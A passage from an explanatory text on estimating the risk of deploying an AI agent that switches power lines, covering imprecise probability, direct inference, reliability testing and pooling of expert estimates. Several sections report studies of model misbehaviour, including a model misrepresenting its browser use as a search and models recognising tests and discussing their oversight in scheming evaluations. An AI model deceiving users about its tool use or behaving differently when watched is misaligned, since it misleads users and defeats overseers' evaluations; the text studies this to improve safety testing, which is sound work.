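Dempster's rule can also give unreasonable results when experts conflict. In a well-known example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure it is concussion, and each gives a brain tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, so after the rule discards the conflict, belief in a tumour is 100%. Yager's rule gives the tumour 0.01% and assigns the other 99.99% to ignorance, which is more sensible but doesn't produce a diagnosis. Lohn concedes that such paradoxes are an important shortcoming and that no rule is always best.

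### A set of credences

Imprecise probability avoids some of these troubles by keeping the ordinary rules of probability without requiring a single credence. It represents a person's opinion as a set of credences, all of which the person regards as compatible with the evidence. An event's lower probability is the smallest probability that any credence in the set assigns to it, and its upper probability is the largest.

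Imprecise credences can also be expressed as betting prices. De Finetti's bookmaker had to buy and sell each ticket at the same price. A bookmaker with imprecise credences might pay up to 0.2 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the outage happens, but refuse to sell one for less than 10 cents. The bookmaker does not trade at prices in between.

If the utility's board uses the whole range of its experts' answers, from 0.2% to 10%, the expected loss from a $50 million outage is between $100,000 and $5 million. The agent saves $1 million, so the expected result of approving it ranges from a gain of $900,000 to a loss of $4 million. The board can see from this range that the decision depends on which expert is right, which it could not see from an average.

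With a narrower range, the board might not need a single number. Approval would have the better expected result under every credence in the set if all of them were below 2%, and rejection would if all were above 2%. An interval of 0.2% to 1.5% would therefore be enough to decide on approval, even though its upper end is more than seven times its lower end.

The board can't rank its options using the actual range, and adding options doesn't help. Suppose better alarms would cost $200,000 and halve the risk. Approving the agent without alarms is best if the probability is below 0.8%, approving it with alarms is best between 0.8% and 3.2%, and rejecting it is best above that. The board can't rule out any of the three, because each is best under some probability in the range.

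A board could choose the option with the best worst case, which here means rejecting the agent. But under that rule, one alarmed expert can block any deployment, however many others disagree. The board could instead weight the two ends of the range. Approval and rejection come out equal with a weight of about 82% on the low end and 18% on the high end. Those weights are equivalent to a single probability of 2%, so choosing weights amounts to choosing a single number.

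The ends of the interval also need justifying. The lowest and highest of five opinions don't bound the truth, and a sixth expert might say 20%. But a set wide enough to be safe can be too wide to learn from. Suppose the board represents complete ignorance by including every credence strictly between 0 and 1 that the agent has a dangerous fault. A good test result, ten times as likely from a sound agent as from a faulty one, divides the odds of a fault by ten for every credence. The set still contains every credence strictly between 0 and 1 afterwards, so a board that starts with this set can never learn anything. To learn from evidence, it has to rule out some credences before it sees the evidence.

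### Risk without probability

Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, would define risk in terms of uncertainty instead of probability. Lohn quotes his view that "probability has to be removed from the definition of risk". On this view, the utility faces a risk because the agent could cause a serious outage and nobody knows whether it will. A probability is one way to describe that uncertainty, but it can describe it poorly.

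The change matters when two cases have the same probability but different evidence. Suppose two utilities each estimate a 2% chance of an equally severe outage, one from sixty winters of records and the other from five guesses. If risk is just probability combined with severity, they face the same risk. Under Aven's definition, the weakness of the second utility's knowledge is part of its risk, so an analyst has to include it when describing the risk.

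Kaplan and Garrick's spread of credence over possible outage rates can express some of this difference. A sceptic would answer that the spread comes from the same five guesses. Both sides have a point, but they disagree mostly about reporting, since the second utility has the same evidence and the same decision to make whichever definition it adopts.

### The board still has to choose

The most serious reply to the sceptics comes from personalists, who argue that the board's decision implies a judgement about the odds even if nobody states a number. Mulargia and colleagues accept that people can't avoid such decisions, because somebody has to approve or reject each power station and decide how much shaking it must withstand.

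They complain that a number from an official method lets everyone avoid responsibility for that decision. Seismologists supply their best estimates, engineers put them into the standard calculation, and the owners can claim to have done what was required. A utility could use an expert panel the same way, approving the agent because the panel's figure was 1.9%. Reporting belief and plausibility would not prevent this, since a board can use two numbers to avoid responsibility as easily as one.

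People also have less practice with the alternatives. Forecasters have spent decades learning to give calibrated probabilities, but calibration is harder to check when the answer is a pair of numbers. If an expert gives many events a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%, almost any frequency in between is compatible with the answer, so it is hard to tell a good expert from a vague one. Lohn admits that belief and plausibility may prove less accurate because people lack practice with them. They may also prove more accurate where it is easier to judge whether an expert is reliable than whether their claims are true, as with a witness in court. But Lohn mainly wants to improve communication, and for that it is enough to also ask experts how strong the evidence is for the harm and how strong it is against it. The utility can ask both questions alongside the usual one without losing anything.

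Mulargia and colleagues would instead look for weak buildings, admit that absolute safety is impossible, and design structures to fail gently. The utility could likewise divide its network into sections so that one bad switching decision cuts off fewer people. This would help whatever the probability of an outage, but it would cost money. Stein and Friedrich note that preparing for the largest possible earthquake without considering its rarity can be uneconomic. If dividing the network cost $100,000 and halved the loss from an outage, it would be worth the money at any outage probability above 0.4%. Four of the five experts' estimates are above that figure and one is below it, so the board could justify the expense without settling on a single probability, though it would still need some view of how likely an outage is.

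## When a frequency applies to one deployment

The board could estimate the chance of the outage from records if a frequency observed in other cases also held for its own. Philosophers use the term direct inference for reasoning from the frequency of an outcome in a group to its probability for one member. Insurers, weather forecasters and doctors do this every day. In an example from Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, 5% of dogs have fleas, so the probability that a neighbour's dog, Flint, has them is 5%.

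The inference is sound when the case belongs to the group, the estimate of the group's frequency is good, nothing known about the case sets it apart from the rest of the group, and the process that produced the frequency stays the same. Flint is a dog, but if he were scratching, the 5% would be a poor guide because the scratching would set him apart from dogs in general.

### What the conditions require

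A one-off deployment can meet these conditions in principle. In *Objective Probability*, the philosopher Henry Kyburg rejects the usual contrast between repeatable and unique events, because every event is unique and also belongs to kinds. Nobody can repeat a particular coin toss, but people treat tosses as repeatable because they have learned that the time, the place and the choice of coin don't affect how often heads comes up. Kyburg also considers whether his friend Sam will be at home tonight. That depends on whether there is a good Western at the cinema or a chemistry exam tomorrow, but someone who has known Sam for years still has a rough idea of how often he goes out. Nobody has yet seen enough deployments of AI agents to learn which differences between them affect how often a harm occurs.

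Kyburg's rule for choosing a frequency allows for imprecise records. He writes each known frequency as an interval, and two intervals conflict if neither lies inside the other. The probability for a case is the interval for a class it belongs to, provided that any of its other classes with a conflicting interval contains that class. Thorn gives the example of whether a southern Californian has a degree. If 25% of Californians have one, and the figure for southern Californians is known only to be between 10% and 40%, the two don't conflict and the probability is 25%. The rule also covers the narrowest class, which contains only Flint. The frequency of fleas in that class must be 0% or 100%, but someone who doesn't know which can only give the interval from 0% to 100%, which contains every other interval and so conflicts with none.

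Thorn argues that Kyburg's rule still allows some inferences it should block, and that any such rule must exclude contrived classes. For example, a vendor could define a class containing this deployment and every past deployment that did no harm. This narrow class has a rate of harm close to zero only because the vendor chose its members by their outcomes. Theories of direct inference exclude such classes by requiring some kind of relevance, but most don't define it.

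This approach gives only a wide range for the utility. At the usual 95% level, 12 bad outcomes in 4,000 software roll-outs are compatible with a rate of 0.16% to 0.52%, four in 500 grid-control changes with 0.22% to 2.0%, and three in 60 AI agents with 1.0% to 14%. The developer's nine harmless releases are compatible with anything from 0% to 34%, which covers all the other intervals, so they don't help narrow the range. The other three intervals do conflict, and none of those classes contains another. If all we know is that two overlapping classes have rates of 40% and 60%, Thorn thinks it reasonable to conclude that the probability is between 40% and 60%. The same reasoning puts the utility's risk between 0.16% and 14%, a slightly wider range than its five experts gave. Even that range could be too narrow, just as Venn's English consumptives might fare better or worse than either group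 they belong to.

Under Lewis's Principal Principle, people should match their credence to a known chance, provided that everything else they know is "admissible". According to Dawid, this might cover information about earlier events, or about events independent of the outcome, but he finds such conditions hard to make precise. The chance of an outage would already reflect the state of the network, so someone who knew it could ignore the sensors' tendency to ice up. A frequency across 500 grid-control changes doesn't reflect anything about this network's sensors, so their tendency to ice up would be a reason to depart from it. The utility has only frequencies, which are therefore much easier to override than chances.

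### Actions inside one deployment

The conditions are easiest to meet when the past cases come from the deployment itself. On an ordinary day, the agent's next switching action resembles thousands it took the week before on the same network, with the same software and staff. The frequency of harm among those actions can serve as *p*, the probability of harm per action, in the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which gives the probability of at least one harm in *n* independent actions.

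When *n* independent test actions have all been harmless, statisticians use the rule of three, which gives about 3/*n* as an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on *p*, the chance that an action causes harm. The chance that all *n* actions are harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If *p* were any higher, *n* harmless actions in a row would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

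After 100,000 clean test actions, the bound is 0.00003. That allows about 30 harms in a million actions, or 60 in the two million that the utility's agent takes in its year of deployment. To hold the chance of any harm to 1%, the utility would need about 300 clean test actions for every action in the deployment. That is roughly 600 million test actions, which would take three centuries at the agent's normal pace.

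Tests are much more informative about frequent events. In the utility's event tree, the agent makes a dangerous rerouting error in 20% of storms, and about 250 independent simulated storms would be enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points.

### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI has tested whether past conversations with a chatbot can be used to predict how often its next version will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations and replaced the old model's last response with one written by the new model. An automated grader counted how often the new responses showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool, and then did the same for real conversations after the release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from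 four deployments.

The forecasts were usually close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the live system. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

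Forecasts were less accurate when they used conversations less similar to those in the deployment. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. These conversations were older and involved other models, but they were still conversations with a chatbot, so the reference class was partly suitable and the forecasts lost only some of their accuracy.

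An agent like the utility's is harder to simulate because the result of each action depends on a constantly changing network. Letting an untested agent act on the live network could cause the outage that the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They then asked another model to tell real sessions from simulated ones, and it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the original session, the matching code and records of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A power network in an ice storm may be harder to imitate than a codebase, and the utility will have fewer past sessions to draw on.

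The method also needs behaviour common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The utility's expert who gave a 1% estimate implied a chance of about one in 200 million per action, a thousand times rarer.

### Extrapolating to rarer behaviour

Jones and colleagues try to forecast behaviour that is too rare to appear in a test. A language model's responses to the same request vary, so it might refuse 9,999 times in 10,000 and comply once. Researchers can estimate the probability that it complies, even though a single attempt would almost certainly produce a refusal. Jones and colleagues call this the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it for every request in a test, then look at how the highest values grow as the number of requests increases.

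In a simplified example of the forecast with invented numbers, the worst of 100 requests produces a harmful response once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Increasing the number of requests tenfold therefore shrinks the exponent from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its size. Jones and colleagues find that this factor stays roughly constant among the worst requests, so the exponent should fall to about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000. At 100,000, the worst request would produce a harmful response about 1.7% of the time. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test, so the forecast is sensitive to those ten requests.

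They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly measuring the probability of one specific harmful answer. Forecasts from 900 requests of the highest probability among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole set of requests. Forecasts from 1,000 requests of the chance of at least one such answer in a whole deployment were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

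That is impressive for events that may never have occurred in the test. But a 20-fold error could turn a true risk of 1% into an estimate of 0.05% or 20%, a wider range than the utility's experts already gave. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment requests come from the same source as test requests, and they checked forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test.

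Later research has made rare behaviour easier to measure, but the results still depend on which requests the researchers use. Angell and colleagues combine their sampling method with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that Jones and colleagues also use, to predict average and worst-case harm on requests they had not tested. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate random prompts, keep the ones with the most extreme responses, generate variations on those, and repeat. If two rounds each keep the worst tenth, and 20% of the next prompts produce responses past the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. As few as 200 evaluations can be enough to estimate how often a model produces, for example, an extremely long answer. However, the estimates vary a great deal with how the researchers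 generate prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say they are not rates to expect in deployment.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise warns that a deliberate or accidental change in the inputs can make catastrophic failures much more common. It also proposes a way to score estimates of rare events. The penalty for an estimate of zero stays finite, unlike under the logarithmic rule, and underestimates can be penalized more heavily than overestimates.

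### Testing for very high reliability

Software engineers ran into these limits decades ago. A frequently quoted requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much failure-free testing it would take to justify such a claim. If a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and the observer began with no opinion about its failure rate, the probability that it will run for another *s* hours is

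*t* / (*t* + *s*).

The program therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. Engineers would have to test it for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years, to establish an even chance that it will last another billion.

For the utility's agent, the formula gives a much higher chance of an outage than the experts on the panel did. After 100,000 clean test actions, the probability that the next two million are also clean is 100,000/2,100,000, or about 5%, which leaves a 95% chance of an outage. The experts gave at most 10%, because they already knew that most switching errors don't black out a town and that networks have protective equipment. Almost all of their confidence must come from this kind of knowledge, because 100,000 tests are too few to justify it.

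The formula would require 198 million clean actions for a 99% chance of a clean year. The rule of three requires 600 million because it sets a higher standard, namely 95% confidence that the risk is no more than 1%.

Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system that engineers tested through 130 failures. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the frequent faults first, and the rest can be very rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

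Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, concluded that their argument still held even though faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. They deny having set a fixed limit on what tests can establish, because that depends on the system. With enough simulated running time, the main doubt is whether the test equipment is trustworthy and would recognise a failure, rather than whether there were enough trials. The utility might be able to simulate 600 million switching actions, but if there were a 1% chance that the simulator treated iced-up lines wrongly and so hid a fatal fault, more runs on the same simulator would not reduce that chance.

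### How the inference breaks down

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but errors are often correlated. If the 100,000 clean actions came from 1,000 simulated situations, each run 100 times, and the agent always responds to a given situation in the same way, the utility has only 1,000 independent trials. The bound is then 0.3% of situations, a hundred times the 0.003% that 100,000 independent trials would give.

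Correlation also makes a second agent less useful as a check on the first. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs for the same task failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are harder than others. If two agents each make errors independently in 1% of situations, both will be wrong in one situation in 10,000. But if all the errors fall in the hardest tenth of situations, where each agent is wrong 10% of the time, still independently, both will be wrong in one in 1,000 situations overall.

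When an agent faces an adversary, the frequency of a harm in ordinary use has little bearing on the risk. Perhaps one possible message in a billion would make the agent open the wrong switch. Normal traffic will almost never include that message, but an attacker who discovers it can send it every day. Jones and colleagues forecast misuse by attackers who don't adjust their requests in response to what the model does, and they don't establish how accurate the forecasts would be for attackers who do.

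Conditions can change even without an attacker. For the typical kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though OpenAI had also altered the models' instructions during those periods. A software update is a more obvious change. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, so engineers need another long period without failures before they can trust the fix. If the vendor updates the agent every month, the utility never has more than a month's record of the version it is using.

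A further difficulty with AI systems is that they can often recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether complete sessions came from tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the sessions in every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. In tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating, the model's written reasoning included discussion of how people were overseeing it in 62% to 76% of sessions, compared with 0.12% of real ones. Because test sessions and real ones differ in a way the model can detect, nobody can assume that the frequency of harm is the same in both, although this doesn't prove that a model behaves better during tests. Simulations built from real conversations largely avoid the problem, since OpenAI found that the model classified only 5.1% of them as tests.

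Some harms also need a rare combination of circumstances. Engineers can load a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry and infer that it will hold lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers usually can't make this kind of inference about software, because it fails when particular events coincide rather than when a load becomes too great.

The 2003 North American blackout involved a failure of this kind. *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (2008) describes how the alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed to report a problem on the network. While operators tried to work out what was happening, three more power lines sagged into trees and switched off. Fifty million people lost power, some for two days. The alarm software's supplier, GE Energy, told The Register (2004) that customers had run it for more than three million hours without triggering the bug, which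 depended on the exact timing of events inside the program. According to a report copied to the Interesting People mailing list, engineers had to slow the software down with deliberate delays while feeding alarms into it before they could reproduce the crash. GE Energy (2004) rejected accounts that its software had caused the blackout, and the alarm failure was only one of the events that led to it.

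By the rule of three, three million hours without a failure imply a failure rate of at most about one per million hours, or just under 1% a year for each utility. But the supplier had more than 100 customers, so the same limit allowed nearly one failure a year across all of them. The record was also weak evidence of how the alarm would behave while several lines were failing, when the operators most needed it.

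### Earlier deployments as the class

The developer's past deployments are another possible class. Suppose that customers have used its nine earlier releases in 20 deployments, none of which caused serious harm. The observed rate is zero, but nobody should conclude that the next deployment carries no risk. Bayesians combine the record with a prior. In the simplest family of priors, the prior acts like a record of *a* imaginary harmful deployments and *b* harmless ones. After *n* real deployments without harm, the probability of harm in the next one is

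*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

The result depends heavily on the imaginary cases:

| Prior | *a* | *b* | Risk before the record | Risk after 20 harmless deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (all rates equally likely) | 1 | 1 | 50% | 4.5% |
| Jeffreys (more weight on rates near 0% and 100%) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 2.4% |
| Firm expectation of about 1% | 1 | 99 | 1% | 0.8% |
| Loose expectation of about 1% | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1% | 0.3% |

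The uniform and Jeffreys priors are standard ways to represent ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini use the uniform prior to ask how far to trust a development method that has always succeeded. After 20 successes, this prior gives a 1/22 chance of failure, or about 4.5%. Williams and colleagues use the Jeffreys formula for misbehaviour that never appeared in their sample, which amounts to adding half a case to the observed count of zero.

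The board's break-even risk is 2%, so it would reject the agent under the two ignorance priors and approve it under the other two, although the record is the same. The ignorance priors are hard to defend here because they give the first deployment an even chance of serious harm. But a prior centred on 1% already reflects somebody's judgement about the agent, so the board would still be relying mainly on an expert.

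The record is more useful as evidence against high estimates. If the 20 deployments were independent and comparable with the utility's, the chance that all of them would be harmless was 12% at a harm rate of 10%, 82% at 1% and 96% at 0.2%. The record therefore favours 1% over 10% by almost seven to one, but barely separates 1% from 0.2%. The experts may have known about these deployments when they gave their answers, in which case the board shouldn't count them again.

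Earlier deployments may differ too much from the new one to be good evidence about it, however many there have been. Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products, and ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system. If the developer's earlier agents needed an operator's approval for each action, or moved boxes in a warehouse, their 20 harmless deployments would give little information about an agent that switches power lines on its own. Earlier models are better evidence when the developer has changed little from one model to the next.

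When a behaviour is common enough to count, its rate in the previous release can be a good estimate of its rate in the next. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. Where the rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. Earlier rates also can't predict a new kind of failure, such as calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1.

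### Which harms have a usable class

The available evidence supports direct inference for some harms much better than for others:

| Kind of harm | Available class | Does the inference hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine switching errors by the utility's agent | Its recent actions on the same network | Yes, while the software, permissions and conditions stay the same |
| Fairly common misbehaviour by a new chatbot | Recent conversations, replayed with the new model | Usually, to within a factor of two to five, with occasional large misses |
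| Rare harmful answers to familiar kinds of request | A test sample of such requests, with a probability for each | Roughly, often to within a factor of ten, if the requests stay similar |
| Harm caused by attackers who adapt | Past and simulated attacks | No, because attackers look for weaknesses that the tests missed |
| Misbehaviour that stops when a model recognises a test | Sessions that the model can't tell from real use | Only if the tests are that realistic |
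| Serious harm from a developer's next deployment | The developer's earlier deployments | Weakly; the record counts against high rates, but the prior largely determines the estimate |
| A day-long outage caused by the agent in an ice storm | None for the whole event; weather records, simulations and drills for its steps | For some of the steps, but not for the outage as a whole |

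## How expert probabilities are gathered and pooled

No records cover the whole path from a switching error to a day-long outage, so the utility's estimate depends mostly on its experts. Their answers can change with how the utility questions them. The rule for combining those answers can also change the decision, because the board should approve the agent if the risk is below 2%, and common rules give estimates from 0.13% to 2.74% for the same five probabilities.

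### Delphi

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) explains why putting experts in a room until they agree often goes wrong. The person who talks most tends to sway the group, even though how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Much of the conversation serves the group's own interests rather than the question, and people feel pressure to conform.

RAND, an American research institute, developed Delphi from the 1950s onwards to avoid these problems. A typical exercise has four steps:

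1. A facilitator sends every expert the same questionnaire, and the experts answer separately, usually with reasons.
2. The facilitator sends back a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
3. The experts reconsider and answer again. There may be several such rounds.
4. The facilitator takes a statistic of the final answers, often the median, as the group's opinion.

Dalkey compared face-to-face discussion with anonymous feedback in 14 groups of 11 to 30 students, who answered about 350 questions of the kind found in almanacs. More often than not, discussion made a group's estimates less accurate and anonymous feedback made them more accurate. Dalkey also points out that the median is always at least as close to the true answer as half of the individual answers are.

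Dalkey (1968) reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that experts' answers usually move closer together from round to round. This may happen because the experts learn from each other's reasons, or only because they don't want to be outliers. Suppose the utility's most worried expert sees that the median is 1% and drops from 10% to 3% without hearing any new argument. The average of the five answers falls from 2.74% to 1.34%, and the board approves the agent although nobody has learned anything new about it. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted to replace it with better-tested questionnaires. A simpler precaution is to keep the first-round answers and ask for a reason whenever someone changes one.

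### A panel of 272

The largest recent example in AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026). They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, from privacy violations to AI-enabled weapons. Experts judged the severity only of risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

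For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues then averaged the experts' distributions. Assuming that organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. That average was 12% when the experts assumed "pragmatic" measures would be taken, although they may not all have imagined the same ones.

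These numbers describe harm across the whole world over five years from all AI systems together. Dividing them by the number of deployments would not give the risk of a particular deployment, because a few systems might account for most of the danger. The study's scale for infrastructure damage rates a city-wide power cut as minor and a local one as negligible, so the utility's outage would rate very low.

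Even for worldwide harm, the 21.5% average summarises what the experts believe and is not a calibrated frequency, as Saeri and colleagues say. Their 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, and the true risk could easily lie outside it. The average also hides how the experts differ. It would be 21.5% if everyone gave that figure, but also if a quarter said 80% and the rest said 2%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the extreme outcomes.

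### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Murray and colleagues followed it in SaferAI's work on cyberattacks and describe it as a modified Delphi. The main change is that the experts talk to each other:

1. Each expert studies the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. For a quantity, the expert also says how likely the truth is to lie within that range.
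2. The facilitator shows everyone the answers without names and leads a discussion. The experts compare evidence and clear up different readings of the question, but they don't have to agree.
3. Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
4. The facilitator combines these, usually with equal weights.

Ranges with different levels of confidence are hard to combine, so the facilitator first converts them to a common level. Suppose an expert's best guess is that the agent will make 10 dangerous errors in a year, and the expert is 60% confident that the number will be between 4 and 25. To get an 80% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives 2 to 30. This is only a rule of thumb, but it stops a cautious expert who gives a wide range from seeming less informed than a careless one who gives a narrow range.

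For the utility, discussion among the experts might matter more than how their estimates are combined. They might discover that only the expert who gave 10% counted storm outages that the agent prolongs. The utility's definition of the harm includes those outages, so the other four should raise their estimates. If the experts had seen only a median of 1%, the one who had read the question correctly would have been under pressure to lower that estimate.

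### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually give each expert an equal say. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by how well they do on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. The method works as follows:

1. The analyst writes seed questions close to the real subject, often ten or more. For the utility, one might ask how many hours repairs took after a particular storm at another company.
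2. For each question, the expert gives three values. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first, a 50% chance that it lies below the second and a 95% chance that it lies below the third.
3. The analyst counts how many true answers fall into each of the four intervals between and beyond these values, and gives the expert a calibration score.
4. The analyst also gives an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
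5. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.
6. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' answers to the real questions.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. With *N* seed questions, the analyst calculates

2*N* Σ *s*ⱼ ln(*s*ⱼ / *p*ⱼ),

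where *s*ⱼ is the share of true answers in interval *j*, and *p*ⱼ is the share the expert should expect there: 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst then looks up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Three experts who each answer 20 seed questions might score like this:

| True answers in the four intervals | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
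| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 |

The score drops so steeply that an expert whose ranges miss the truth 10 times in 20 gets almost no weight, even if those ranges are twice as informative as anyone else's.

Researchers disagree about whether such weights make a panel more accurate than equal weights would, but they can change the result. If the 10% expert did best on the seed questions and earned half the total weight, with the rest shared equally, the utility's average would rise from 2.74% to about 5.5%. If that expert earned no weight, it would fall to about 0.9%. The choice of seed questions therefore matters a lot. Good ones exist for storms and repair times, but the greatest uncertainty is about how operators will respond to the agent's errors, and hardly anyone has recorded the data needed to write seed questions about that.

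### Pooling the five answers

Let *p*ᵢ be expert *i*'s probability and *w*ᵢ the expert's weight, with weights that add up to 1. The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities:

*P* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ.

The logarithmic pool instead takes the weighted geometric mean of the odds:

*P* / (1 − *P*) = Π (*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ))^*w*ᵢ.

Taking logarithms turns this into an ordinary average of the experts' log-odds. Some forecasters then extremize the result, which means that they multiply the pooled log-odds by a number above 1 and so push the probability towards 0 or 1. With equal weights, a multiplier of 1.5, and the earlier figures of a $50 million loss and a $1 million saving, the rules compare as follows:

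| Rule | Estimate | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | $500,000 | Approve |
| Linear pool | 2.74% | $1,370,000 | Reject |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.17% | $584,000 | Approve |
| Logarithmic pool, log-odds × 1.5 | 0.13% | $64,000 | Approve |

The highest estimate is about twenty times the lowest, although the experts' answers are the same in every row.

The linear pool depends heavily on high answers. The answer of 10% accounts for almost three-quarters of the 2.74%. If the expert who said 0.2% had said 0.002%, the linear pool would fall only to 2.70%, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 1.17% to 0.47%. A single answer of 0% would make the logarithmic pool zero, whatever the other four experts said. Anyone who uses the logarithmic pool for a rare harm should therefore ask very confident experts how they can tell 0.002% from 0.2%.

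The logarithmic pool can also give an event a different probability when someone splits the event into parts. Suppose two experts both give the outage a 5% chance. One divides it into 4% for a first outage in winter and 1% for the rest of the year, and the other does the opposite. Pooling each part logarithmically gives about 2% for winter and 2% for the rest, a total of 4%, although both experts said 5%. The linear pool gives 2.5% for each part and 5% in total.

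### Shared and separate evidence

The right pooling rule depends on whether the experts saw the same evidence. Suppose two engineers start from a 1% risk, or odds of 1 to 99, and each sees a test result that triples the odds, so each now says 2.9%. If they saw the same test, 2.9% is the right pooled estimate. If they saw two independent tests, someone who knew both results would triple the odds twice and say 8.3%. Any average of the engineers' answers would still be 2.9%, which understates the risk when the tests are independent.

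Averaging suits experts who have read the same evidence. The linear pool makes sense if the board thinks one expert has the right model of the agent but can't tell which. The logarithmic pool makes more sense if the experts all judge the same evidence with random error and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. If the right answer is 1% and two experts say 0.1% and 10%, the linear pool is about 5% and the logarithmic pool is close to 1%.

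Extremizing assumes that the experts have different evidence. A multiplier of 1 is right if they all have the same evidence. A multiplier of 5 would be right if five experts had started from even odds and then each drawn on independent evidence, and it would give about one in four billion, the same as Dempster's rule. A multiplier of 1.5 assumes a modest amount of separate evidence. Forecasters with a long record can choose the multiplier that would have worked best in the past, but the utility's panel has no such record.

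Starting from even odds is also a strange assumption about a rare harm. Evidence moves people away from wherever they started, so the pool should move away from that starting point rather than from 50%. If the experts' shared starting point has log-odds *ℓ*₀ and their answers have average log-odds *ℓ*, the extremized log-odds are

*ℓ*₀ + 1.5(*ℓ* − *ℓ*₀).

For the utility, the result varies greatly with the starting point:

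| Shared starting point | Extremized estimate |
|---|---|
| 50% (even odds) | 0.13% |
| 5% (AI agents running physical equipment) | 0.56% |
| 1% | 1.3% |
| 0.3% (large software roll-outs) | 2.3% |

Depending on the starting point, extremizing can thus give a probability of an outage nine times lower than the logarithmic pool's, or one high enough for the board to reject the agent. Someone has to pick a reference class to set that starting point, which is the problem the utility hoped its experts would solve.

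### New evidence after pooling

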